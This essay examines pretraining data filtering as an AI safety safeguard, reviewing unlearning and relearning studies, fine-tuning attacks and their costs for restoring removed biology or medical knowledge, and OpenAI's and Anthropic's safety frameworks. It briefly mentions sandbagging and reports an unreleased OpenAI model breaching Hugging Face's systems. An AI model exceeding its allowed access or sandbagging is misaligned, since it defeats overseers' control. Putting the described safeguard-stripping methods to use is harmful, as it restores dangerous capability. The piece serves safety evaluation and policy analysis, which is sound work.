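Developers often distil models simply to make them cheaper to run, so the same student could be a cost-saving measure at one company and a safeguard at another. Purpose therefore doesn't determine whether distilling from a teacher that refuses counts as a mitigation. The teacher is also a poor pre-mitigation baseline because it is often larger, and a gap between its score and the student's may come from size as well as from the refusals. A fair comparison would need a second student, distilled in the same way from a teacher that doesn't refuse.

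### What purpose is still good for

A defender of the purpose test could accept all this and reply that the test is meant to decide what a developer has to answer for, not to measure danger. Company A says it removed weapons papers, so an outside reviewer can ask how it found them, how many it missed and whether it will apply the same filter to its next model. Company B made no such claim. If another department buys a journal subscription next year, a later model could learn what the current one doesn't know, without anyone thinking to tell the safety team.

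I think this reply is mostly right, but motive is a poor basis for accountability because it is hard to check and easy to redescribe.

 

A better basis is whether the developer relies on the missing data as a reason to consider the model safe. Protein Set Transformer's developers do this when they point to the scarcity of human viruses in its training data, regardless of why those viruses are scarce. If Company B cites gaps in its model's knowledge to justify weaker safeguards, it should likewise have to show how deep those gaps are, and test the model again if it ever buys the journals.

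## What experiments show about absent and recoverable capability

A developer that relies on gaps in its model's knowledge has to show how deep those gaps are. The clearest way is to compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data. Researchers who also attack the filtered model can estimate all three readings of pre-mitigation capability. Only a few published studies have trained such pairs, mostly with models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

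### Telling ignorance from concealment

A model can score badly on a subject it has learned well, and asking it more questions may not reveal that knowledge. Researchers therefore use two other measurements.

One measure is held-out loss, which is how poorly the model predicts real text on the subject that it didn't train on. For each token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.4, and 0.05 gives 3.0. The tester makes no request, so the model has nothing to refuse. If a filtered model predicts virology papers as well as its unfiltered counterpart does, it has learned a good deal of virology, however it responds to questions about viruses.

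A high loss is weaker evidence of ignorance, because some methods raise it without removing much knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared several ways of keeping medical knowledge out of models with up to 1 billion weights. One was RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. At the largest size, RMU raised the model's loss on correct answers to medical questions by 4.69, and the paper's own method raised it by 4.09. But the RMU model needed only 0.15 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, while the other model needed 2.09 million.

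That second measurement is relearning speed. Testers fine-tune the model on the missing subject and measure how much text it needs to match its unfiltered counterpart, since latent knowledge usually comes back quickly. In Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment, the unlearned model caught up after 13 million tokens, while models trained on filtered data needed 85 million to 92 million. Roland and colleagues instead gave every model about 0.5 million tokens on the missing subject and measured how much of the gap remained. They describe this as a limited attack and expect a larger one to restore part of the capability even in filtered models.

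Fine-tuning on irrelevant text can also reveal suppressed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working, and the model's knowledge of the subject returned. That knowledge can't have come from the articles, so it must have been in the weights all along. The filtered models' scores didn't change after the same training.

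The results of relearning tests depend on the tester's skill. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that none of several well-known unlearning methods could prevent relearning once the attacker searched a wide enough range of learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights. A tester who tries only one rate could conclude that a model is robust when the attack was just poor. Rathi and Radford therefore gave each model the rate that restored its knowledge fastest, as did Glarou and Jaggi.

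### How much a filter removes

O'Brien and colleagues trained the largest language models of disclosed size in these experiments, with 6.9 billion weights each. They had another language model compile a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter dropped every training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their weaker filter did the same for most of pretraining, but in the final stage a classifier checked the flagged documents and kept some. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

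The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, which consists of multiple-choice biology questions that are related to weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also built a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options together, and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. The filtered models scored near chance on this second test and had no apparent loss of ability outside biology. Filtering also lowered scores on the first test, but circuit breaking lowered them more.

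Anthropic's own study found a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They pretrained pairs of models, one filtered and one not, and drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. They describe the models only as medium-sized. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they report as a 33% relative reduction. The calculation first subtracts the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

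(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The filtered model kept 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. If a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses among four options on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Under that assumption, on a test of 1,000 questions, the unfiltered model would answer about 116 correctly without guessing and the filtered model about 77.

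The filter removed about a third of the tested knowledge, but the unfiltered model had little of it to begin with. The result is also imprecise, since each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the true reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. Standard tests of general knowledge, science, prose and code showed no significant drop. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work, so their study measures as-trained capability and that of the unfiltered counterpart, but not recoverable capability.

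One of Chen and colleagues' filters failed. The classifier that did best on synthetic test documents needed too much compute to run on everything, so they used it to recheck documents that a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Developers therefore can't use a classifier's accuracy on test documents to infer what a model failed to learn.

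Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens as well as whole documents. A harmless document can contain a few useful sentences on an unwanted subject, and models learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. In their most effective method, a classifier marks medical tokens, the researchers replace them with a blank symbol, and the model is not trained to predict them.

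For their largest model, token filtering produced the 7,000-fold gap in effective training compute, or compute slowdown, on medical text. Removing whole documents produced only about a 30-fold slowdown. After further training to answer questions, the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. The models with token filtering also gave free-form answers to health questions that an AI grader judged about ten times less correct. One wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Filtering also made the models slightly worse at biology, the nearest subject that the researchers wanted to keep.

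Filtering works less well when a model can learn much the same thing from the remaining data. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, leaving out those about deadlines or time limits. It still predicted the omitted kind of story as well as a model trained on unfiltered data that had completed 65% of its training, presumably because stories on other topics use most of the same language. A dangerous subject that depends mainly on general chemistry could be similarly hard to remove.

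### Why the gap grows with model size

In Rathi and Radford's experiments the gap grew under both kinds of filtering, because filtered models improve more slowly on the missing subject as training compute increases. In simplified form, suppose that with compute C the unfiltered model's loss is k × C^(−a) and the filtered model's loss is m × C^(−b), where b is smaller than a. Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute the unfiltered model would need to match the filtered one. Dividing C by that amount gives

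slowdown = (m/k)^(1/a) × C^(1 − b/a).

Since b is smaller than a, the slowdown grows with C. If b were half of a, a hundredfold increase in compute would make the slowdown ten times larger.

Roland and colleagues also found a widening gap in language models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models trained on protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. One test measured how closely the models' predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered models improved by 0.196 on viral proteins and the filtered ones by 0.071. On other proteins, both improved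 by about 0.23.

The filtered models still got better at the subject the filter was meant to remove. This matters because a capability threshold is an absolute level. In the invented example, a larger pair of models might score 62 with the filter and 95 without it, instead of 45 and 72. The filter would look more effective because the gap would have grown from 27 points to 33, but the filtered model would be over the threshold of 60.

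### What it takes to teach the missing subject

A 7,000-fold slowdown measures how inefficiently the model learned medicine from text with the medical content removed. An attacker can fine-tune the model directly on medical text, so the slowdown doesn't mean that they have to do 7,000 times as much work.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood this kind of attack far longer than the post-training safeguards the researchers tested. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long. The researchers stopped there and acknowledge that this isn't much training in absolute terms. An attacker who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage a few thousand more.

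The amount of text needed varies enormously between studies:

| Study | Model weights | Missing subject | Fine-tuning tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.1 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85–92 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biological threats | Up to 305 million, as Maiwald and colleagues read the result |
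| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Less than 1.4 billion (parts of proteins, not words) |

Some of this variation probably comes from differences in what each study counted as recovered capability. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their models on medical papers and tested them on other medical papers. The unfiltered baseline had trained on educational web pages and received no additional training on papers, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how medical papers are written. Roland and colleagues reduced this problem by including papers on other subjects, in the same format, in every model's training data. A developer that states the attacker's budget therefore also needs to state what would count as failure.

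Glarou and Jaggi then tried to make relearning harder. They first filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. During pretraining on the rest, after every 50 ordinary steps, they inserted one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of step change the weights θ in opposite directions:

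- ordinary step: θ → θ − η × (gradient of the loss on permitted text)
- suppression step: θ → θ + c × η × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

Here the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, η is the learning rate and c sets the strength of the suppression. At 1 billion weights, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match the unfiltered model, over 20 times as many as the model that was only filtered. At 113 million weights, the smallest size tested, it needed only three times as many. General performance barely changed, although the suppressed model did somewhat worse than the filtered one on biology questions.

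The improvement is large only in relative terms. Filtering alone resisted relearning for about one book's worth of text, and suppression for about 20 books' worth, or 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. Every method tested eventually failed. The suppressed model also relearned medicine much more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had encountered more medical text. Slow relearning is therefore good evidence that a capability is hard to recover, but it doesn't prove that the model never encountered the subject.

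The most pessimistic result of 2026 comes from the protein models. Maiwald and colleagues almost entirely restored the models' performance by fine-tuning them on the viral proteins that the filter had removed. Renting the chips cost less than $80, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one run of O'Brien and colleagues' attack would cost about $50, assuming the reported 17 hours on two chips covered all four of that team's runs. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost $170 at the same rental price. The amateur with $1,000 in the invented example could afford a run at either price.

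The cost rose with model size, roughly in proportion between the two largest protein models. If that continued, a model 100 times larger would cost up to about $8,000 to restore, which is more than most amateurs would spend but trivial for a well-funded group. Findings on the longer trend conflict. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. However, Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

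Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing. O'Brien and colleagues used existing documents from the project that created the WMDP test, whose datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. Those documents are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Assembling truly dangerous material would require expertise as well as money, though O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody knows how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it could do. This obstacle is much smaller for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

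An attacker might not need the filtered-out data to recover some of the lost capability. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its score on predictions about viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead, but that lead offers little reassurance if the concern is whether the filtered model reaches an absolute threshold.

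### When the missing information is in the prompt

Filtering pretraining data affects what a model remembers, but does much less to stop it from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models did poorly in the "closed-book" version and well in the "open-book" version, where the abstract was in the prompt.

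Circuit breaking partly made up for this weakness. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking often failed to answer even when the prompt included the abstract, because circuit breaking interferes with processing the subject as well as recalling it. The combination also resisted prompts with worked examples better than filtering alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

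It isn't obvious how much the open-book result should worry a developer. O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little when a search tool can find the dangerous passage, because the person using the model can find it too. That argument is persuasive for questions that a single abstract answers, but less so for a task that involves finding forty papers, noticing which ones contradict each other and working out why an experiment failed. The open-book questions didn't test that kind of task, and a strong general model with search might help a great deal with it, even if the model began with no special knowledge of the subject.

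A developer could report scores with and without search to show how much of the filter's protection disappears once the model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could use this effect deliberately by giving a filtered model access to a restricted library only when it is serving trusted users, which would work for a model behind an API but not for published weights.

### From small models to frontier models

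None of these studies took a model that could give serious help with a weapon and showed that filtering brought it below a capability threshold. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test. The questions cover facts, but a real attack would also require planning, troubleshooting and probably the use of tools. A filter could remove the facts and leave most of the other skills intact. Tests on released models come closer to the real danger, but there is usually no unfiltered version to compare them with.

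Medicine may also be easier to separate from the rest of the web than dangerous knowledge is from useful science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and that it hasn't produced durable safeguards for some narrower scientific topics. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with the help of models far more capable than the ones they were training, and they point out that such help becomes harder to find as the trained model approaches the frontier.

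Missed documents could matter more at larger scale. At the setting that caught 98% of its targets, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier would miss 20,000 of a million target documents, nearly as many as the 24,453 they used to attack their own models. Shilov and colleagues and Rathi and Radford found that even a few labelling errors weakened a filter considerably. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford therefore suggest that the benefit of filtering might grow with model size up to a point, then shrink as very capable models learn the subject from the documents the filter misses. They found that removing more borderline text can compensate for a poor classifier, though this somewhat reduces general ability.

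None of these studies put its language models through the extensive reinforcement learning that teaches leading models to reason through long problems. O'Brien and colleagues tested base models, and Rathi and Radford added only fairly simple training on questions and conversations. A model with that reinforcement learning and a good knowledge of ordinary biology might work out some of what the filter removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists learning dangerous capabilities from harmless data as an open question, including how much data it would take and how the answer changes with scale. A developer can't answer this question with a pair of small models, because the ability to fill in the gaps may appear only in a large model.

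## How OpenAI's framework introduced and then dropped the term

A company's safety framework determines how closely its staff must study a data filter before they release a model. OpenAI based the first version of its framework on pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores, then dropped both terms sixteen months later. The new version is clearer about which model to test but makes a data filter easier to overlook.

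### Two ratings from the same tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each category. It called these ratings risk levels but defined them mostly by what the model could do. For example, a model would be rated high for CBRN weapons if it helped someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a CBRN threat.

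OpenAI planned to give each model two ratings per category by running the same evaluations on a version without mitigations and a version with them. In OpenAI's made-up example scorecard, a model is rated medium for persuasion before mitigations because its writing is about as persuasive as a newspaper op-ed, and low after mitigations because its writing is only as persuasive as a low-quality article.

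OpenAI wanted the pre-mitigation rating to reflect the "worst known case". Testers would test base models with carefully chosen prompts, as well as versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse "without any mitigations in place". They would repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubled.

### A base model with a mitigation inside it

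On the next page, OpenAI gave examples of mitigations: tighter internal compartmentalization, access limited to trusted users, refusals, "redacting training data" and alerts to distribution partners. Redaction is the only one that can change the base model.

A base model trained on redacted data therefore fits only part of OpenAI's description. Testers could use it for the pre-mitigation rating because it is a base model, but OpenAI's list counts redacting the training data as a mitigation, so the rating would come after a mitigation. Reading "without any mitigations in place" as describing only the fine-tuned versions doesn't help much, because testers would make those versions from the same redacted base model.

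Suppose the invented model's threshold of 60, from earlier sections, marks the start of "high". Whether the model reaches "high" then depends on how the framework is read. If testers can use the base model as they find it, the score is about 45. If "any mitigations" includes the filter, they need the unfiltered counterpart, which scores 72. The instruction to fine-tune for the particular misuse suggests recoverable capability instead, which was 52 or 68 depending on the attacker's budget, and OpenAI didn't specify a budget.

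OpenAI may have thought of redacting training data as a step to take after a bad test result. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the testing of o1-preview, takes this view, explaining that a high rating would have required extra safeguards before release, such as removing weapons-related training data. In that order, the meaning of "pre-mitigation" is clear, because the unfiltered model exists and testers have already scored it. But removing pretraining data after testing means pretraining the model again, so a developer that expected a high rating would sensibly filter the data the first time.

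In practice, OpenAI used the term more narrowly. The *o1 system card* (2024) describes using safety classifiers to keep harmful or sensitive content out of the training data. For its radiological and nuclear tests, OpenAI had nine experts work with a "pre-mitigation model", defined as an unreleased model "not trained with safety refusals". By that definition, a model can be pre-mitigation even if its training data was filtered, so the rating measures as-trained capability. The filtering may have made little difference for o1, since the harmful content OpenAI mentions is explicit material such as child sexual abuse images, which is unrelated to nuclear weapons. But the same definition would also cover a model whose developer had removed nuclear physics from the training data.

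### What each rating decided

The two ratings triggered different duties:

| Rating in any category | Consequence under the 2023 framework |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-mitigation high or critical | OpenAI must harden its security against theft of the model |
| Pre-mitigation critical | OpenAI also needs dependable evidence that the model won't start critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to |
| Post-mitigation high or critical | OpenAI can't deploy the model |
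| Post-mitigation critical | OpenAI can't develop the model further, except to make it safer |

OpenAI gave the example of a newly trained model rated high for persuasion. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, accepts the rating. Staff then propose mitigations and strengthen security against groups likely to steal the model, such as foreign disinformation operations. They keep testing the model with and without the mitigations, and OpenAI releases it only after the post-mitigation rating falls to medium and an outside audit confirms that rating. If filtering the pretraining data keeps the pre-mitigation rating at medium, none of these steps is required.

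The choice of reading has its clearest consequences for security. OpenAI's stated purpose was to stop thieves from getting around its mitigations. A thief can remove refusals cheaply but has to retrain the model to undo a data filter, so the most useful score here is the capability a thief could recover on a likely budget. A group capable of robbing a leading AI company could probably spend $1 million on fine-tuning, which would raise the invented model's score to 68. A security team that saw only its score of 45 would think there was much less to protect.

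The deployment decision had a different weakness. The post-mitigation rating counts every safeguard, so it clearly includes the filter. OpenAI intended to look for the worst known case here too. But the invented model's score of 5 with its refusals on gives little evidence of how hard they would be to get past, because a test of biology knowledge isn't designed to measure that.

The two ratings together could also mislead readers about what the safeguards had achieved. If testers used the filtered base model, the scorecard would show a fall from 45 to 5, all of it attributed to the later safeguards, and would omit the 27 points that the filter had removed.

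OpenAI kept using these labels into 2025. For instance, OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports a medium rating overall for "OpenAI o3-mini (Pre-Mitigation)".

### Testing the model that OpenAI plans to release

In February 2025, OpenAI announced in its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) that it was revising the framework. The new version, published that April, has no pre-mitigation or post-mitigation ratings. OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no practical part in its work. That left two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The first models released under this version were o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* places below High in every category.

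In the new version of the framework, testers examine the "deployment candidate model", the one OpenAI intends to release, and try to approximate the full capability that the relevant adversary could extract from it. OpenAI tells them to use the most capable settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which "may require a separate model variant".

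This settles most of the ambiguity. For a filtered model OpenAI offers only through its own servers, testers remove the refusals and leave the filter, so they measure as-trained capability. The invented model scores 45, and testers don't need to know what it would have scored without the filter. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, credits the new version with clearer thinking about how evaluations and mitigations fit together. I agree, although the new version also requires less fine-tuning. The 2023 framework called for versions fine-tuned for misuse regardless of release plans, whereas testers now decide whether to fine-tune based on the access OpenAI expects to give.

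OpenAI also stopped judging safeguards by rerunning capability evaluations on the safeguarded model, which it called a "flawed approach". It now identifies the ways a harm could happen, matches safeguards to each one and tests how well those safeguards work. The new method is clearly better for judging refusals.

The criticism is only partly right for a data filter. A capability test is a sensible first check of whether the filter worked, though it can't measure how hard the filter would be to undo. When a model has been trained on filtered data, OpenAI's new procedure still starts with a capability test on a safeguarded model, because the deployment candidate already includes the filter's effects. If the score is low enough, the procedure can end there.

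### Why nobody has to examine a successful filter

One of the 2025 version's two main documents, the Capabilities Report, compiles the test results for the Safety Advisory Group. If the automated test results stay below levels chosen in advance, the Group may conclude that the model hasn't reached High and recommend "no further action". It can also ask for deeper research, or find that the model has crossed the threshold.

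A Safeguards Report covers the protections a model needs once it reaches a threshold. It sets out the ways severe harm could happen, the evidence that each safeguard works, the remaining risk and any important limitations.

OpenAI counts data filtering as a safeguard. In an appendix, it lists "unlearning or training-data filtering" among the measures that could support a claim of robustness, meaning that malicious users can't elicit the dangerous capability from the model. Evidence for that claim belongs in a Safeguards Report. But if filtering keeps the model below the High capability threshold, OpenAI doesn't have to write one.

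Suppose one company filters its biology data and gets a model that scores 45 without refusals. Another company doesn't filter, gets a model that scores 72, and trains it to refuse very reliably. Only the second company has to show how well its safeguard holds up. The first would have needed a Safeguards Report too if its filter had worked less well and left the model at 61, so the framework requires the most evidence about filters that don't lower the score enough.

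Several other protections depend on the same threshold. OpenAI requires its full list of security controls for models at High. It promises to publish information about safeguards for models beyond High, and says it may seek outside stress tests of them, particularly for those models. A filtered model at 45 could get none of these protections, even though a thief with $1 million could raise it to 68.

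The low rating can also pass to later models. An OpenAI footnote says that a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. This is reasonable for an ordinary weak model, which rarely becomes an expert after a little fine-tuning, but riskier for a filtered one. A team might fine-tune the hypothetical model on medical papers for hospital customers and unintentionally restore some of the missing biology, and the exception would apply only if someone at OpenAI suspected this. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up on medical text after only about 0.1 million tokens.

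A Safeguards Report might not reveal much about a filter anyway. The robustness tests OpenAI suggests are attempts to break the safeguards, counts of jailbreaks found in earlier deployments, and results from jailbreak benchmarks and public bounties. These suit refusals well, but none specifically measures how quickly a model relearns a subject. Testers trying to break the safeguards could still choose to fine-tune the model, and OpenAI describes the list as illustrative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticizes the safeguards sections for setting no level of assurance, so it is unclear how convincing the evidence would have to be.

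OpenAI handles inability differently when the danger comes from a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues harmful aims of its own. One possible argument that such a model is safe is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". OpenAI lists the safeguards that could support this argument as "not applicable", because a capability evaluation is enough to establish it. Yet a developer could create the inability deliberately, perhaps by removing text about hacking and evading monitors from the training data. The evaluation would show that the model failed the tasks, but no one would have to assess how long the inability would last. OpenAI does allow safeguards against malicious users, including filtering, to support the case that a misaligned model is adequately guarded against, so a thorough report could still cover the filter.

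OpenAI's treatment of filtering may come from a more general assumption, stated in its list of changes, that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". That is true of refusals, monitoring and access limits, so a company that thinks mainly about those safeguards can measure capability in one report and safeguards in another without much overlap. A filter belongs in both reports because it is a safeguard that works by reducing capability.

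### Provisions that could still catch it

OpenAI partly solves the problem with its rule that testers should consider fine-tuning a model before OpenAI releases the weights, as they did for gpt-oss. OpenAI also treats releasing weights, or letting customers fine-tune a model, as a significant change that can make earlier reports outdated. A filtered model that was safe enough behind an API would therefore need another assessment before OpenAI released its weights.

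The main gap is theft. A thief gets more access than OpenAI expected to give anyone, so tests based on expected access may not include what a thief could do. The framework addresses theft with strong security, but requires it only once a model reaches High. This reasoning is circular for a filtered model. OpenAI may skip the fine-tuning tests because it doesn't expect to lose the weights, and may skip the stronger security because the model came out below High on the remaining tests. OpenAI may well protect all its leading models carefully anyway, but the framework doesn't require it to do so for models rated below High.

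OpenAI also regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model could do in the real world. It says it takes this uncertainty into account but doesn't specify a margin. A margin of 5 points would leave the invented model at 50, while a margin of 15 would bring it to the threshold. Past gains from better prompts and tools might give a reasonable margin for an ordinary model, but they wouldn't show how much knowledge an attacker could restore after filtering.

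The framework has a more specific rule for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. If testers can't overcome it, they can use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it. OpenAI could adopt a similar rule for filters, using an estimate of recoverable capability as the upper bound. Developers would then have a reason to run the fine-tuning tests, since good results could replace a pessimistic estimate.

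The best defence of the current text is that the Safety Advisory Group considers all the available evidence and doesn't have to follow the scores mechanically. A Capabilities Report should include any observation that affects how to interpret the results, which surely covers a deliberate pretraining filter, and the Group could respond by requesting a fine-tuning study. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. It promises to publish any context about a model's development that was decisive in the choice to deploy it.

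A careful panel could use these powers to examine a filter thoroughly. But it would first have to recognise that the low score needs explaining, and the framework doesn't direct it to ask whether the data was filtered. Outsiders would also have trouble telling whether the panel had asked. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another critique, objects to the removal of persuasion from the framework and argues that a company should track risks long before they become problems. The same argument applies to filtered models, which might at least have been rated medium under the old scale and so marked as worth watching. Now a model that scores 45 has the same formal status as one that scores 5.

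### OpenAI's 2026 documents

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It uses three tiers of capability, and the second and third tiers for weapons repeat much of the wording of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI again treats test results as lower bounds and relies on holistic judgement. The new framework doesn't specify whether testers should use a version of the model without refusals, and it doesn't mention data filtering. When OpenAI (2026) announced it, the company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

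The document does improve the treatment of filters in one way, by giving OpenAI a place to report how robust a filter is, though it doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to test this. OpenAI commits to a model report for every model in scope, covering the risk assessment and the mitigations. Legal definitions, including thresholds for computing power, determine the scope, so a low biology score wouldn't exempt a model. OpenAI also has to record why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. For a filtered model, an obvious example is cheap fine-tuning after a theft.

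OpenAI has also become more willing to act before it is certain. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. In September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation. This caution would help with a filtered model only if OpenAI applied it to recoverable capability too.

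OpenAI now intends to change the Preparedness Framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was in progress, after another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, described plans to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but didn't discuss how to test a model trained on filtered data. OpenAI was still using the 2025 definition of Critical when it released Astra in September.

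Astra shows why the rewrite may still need to address built-in safeguards. Its main protections against cyber misuse are refusals, classifiers and efforts to detect and disrupt attackers, all of which come after pretraining. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also partly attributes Astra's better alignment to the composition of its pretraining data. Astra still reached the cyber threshold, so OpenAI still had to examine the other safeguards, but testers can't remove the safety measure built in during pretraining.

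## How other developers' frameworks treat built-in safeguards

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a filtered model that scores low enough may never need a report on its filter. Other companies word their tests differently, and small differences can change the result. Anthropic's policy is the most useful comparison because one version specified which safeguards testers had to remove, and a later version dropped that rule.

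### Does a filter obscure a capability or prevent it?

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, let Anthropic keep a model under baseline protections, called ASL-2, as long as it could show that the model was far enough below the policy's capability thresholds. Otherwise the model needed ASL-3 protections, which are meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and weight theft by most non-state groups.

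Anthropic told testers to assume that attackers might jailbreak a model or steal its weights. The testers therefore had to evaluate models without safety mechanisms "that could obscure these capabilities", such as harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse.

If a data filter also obscures a capability, testers need a version of the model trained without the filter. For the invented model, that version scores 72, above the threshold of 60, and Anthropic would have to pretrain it or estimate its score. If the filter instead prevents the capability from forming, testers can use the filtered model and remove only its refusals, which gives a score of 45.

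"Prevents" is the more natural reading, and it fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that training on unrelated articles restored what circuit breaking had suppressed, but not what filtering had kept out. On this reading, a developer that uses shallow unlearning has to test the model from before the unlearning, while a developer that filters its data can test its finished model, even if the two finished models have the same score.

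The filtered model's test doesn't end at 45, however, because Anthropic also told testers to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning, better prompts and added tools. A footnote allowed for someone stealing the model, or using Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, and modifying it so that it reached a threshold. That is very close to recoverable capability. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic didn't make this depend on how it planned to release the model.

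The weak point was the attacker's budget, which Anthropic left vague. It had in mind a "moderately resourced group" without much custom infrastructure or any confidential information, but gave no figure. Fine-tuning on public biology papers would presumably be within such a group's means. The seven-figure attack on gpt-oss might not be, since it relied on good reinforcement learning infrastructure. The hypothetical model could therefore score anywhere from 52 to 68. Anthropic strictly required fine-tuning only for following instructions, using tools and refusing less. None of this teaches a model biology, so a team that did the minimum would still get 45.

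Anthropic's first policy was more specific. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists "using 1% of compute for elicitation" among the details that Anthropic replaced in October 2024. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, 1% would be roughly 5.5 billion tokens of further training, about 18 times as much as they used in their attack. Testers could have used that 1% on other kinds of elicitation, but an outsider could at least check the number. The replacement standard, matching the expected efforts of potential adversaries, is more realistic but leaves more to the company's judgement.

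### Who has to prove what

Version 2.2 also placed the burden of proof on Anthropic, which would act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Testers had to explain why a model got its results and forecast whether further training would raise its score before the next round of tests. Deliberate data filtering would be an obvious part of the explanation for a low biology score.

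This is a good rule for filtered models. If a developer has measured a score of 45 but hasn't tried serious fine-tuning, it hasn't shown that a thief couldn't raise the score to 60, so the stronger safeguards apply until the developer has shown this.

Anthropic applied the same principle to an ordinary model. In a trial on planning to acquire biological weapons, people using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 gives the ASL-3 threshold as 2.8 times. Anthropic still applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 because the company was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

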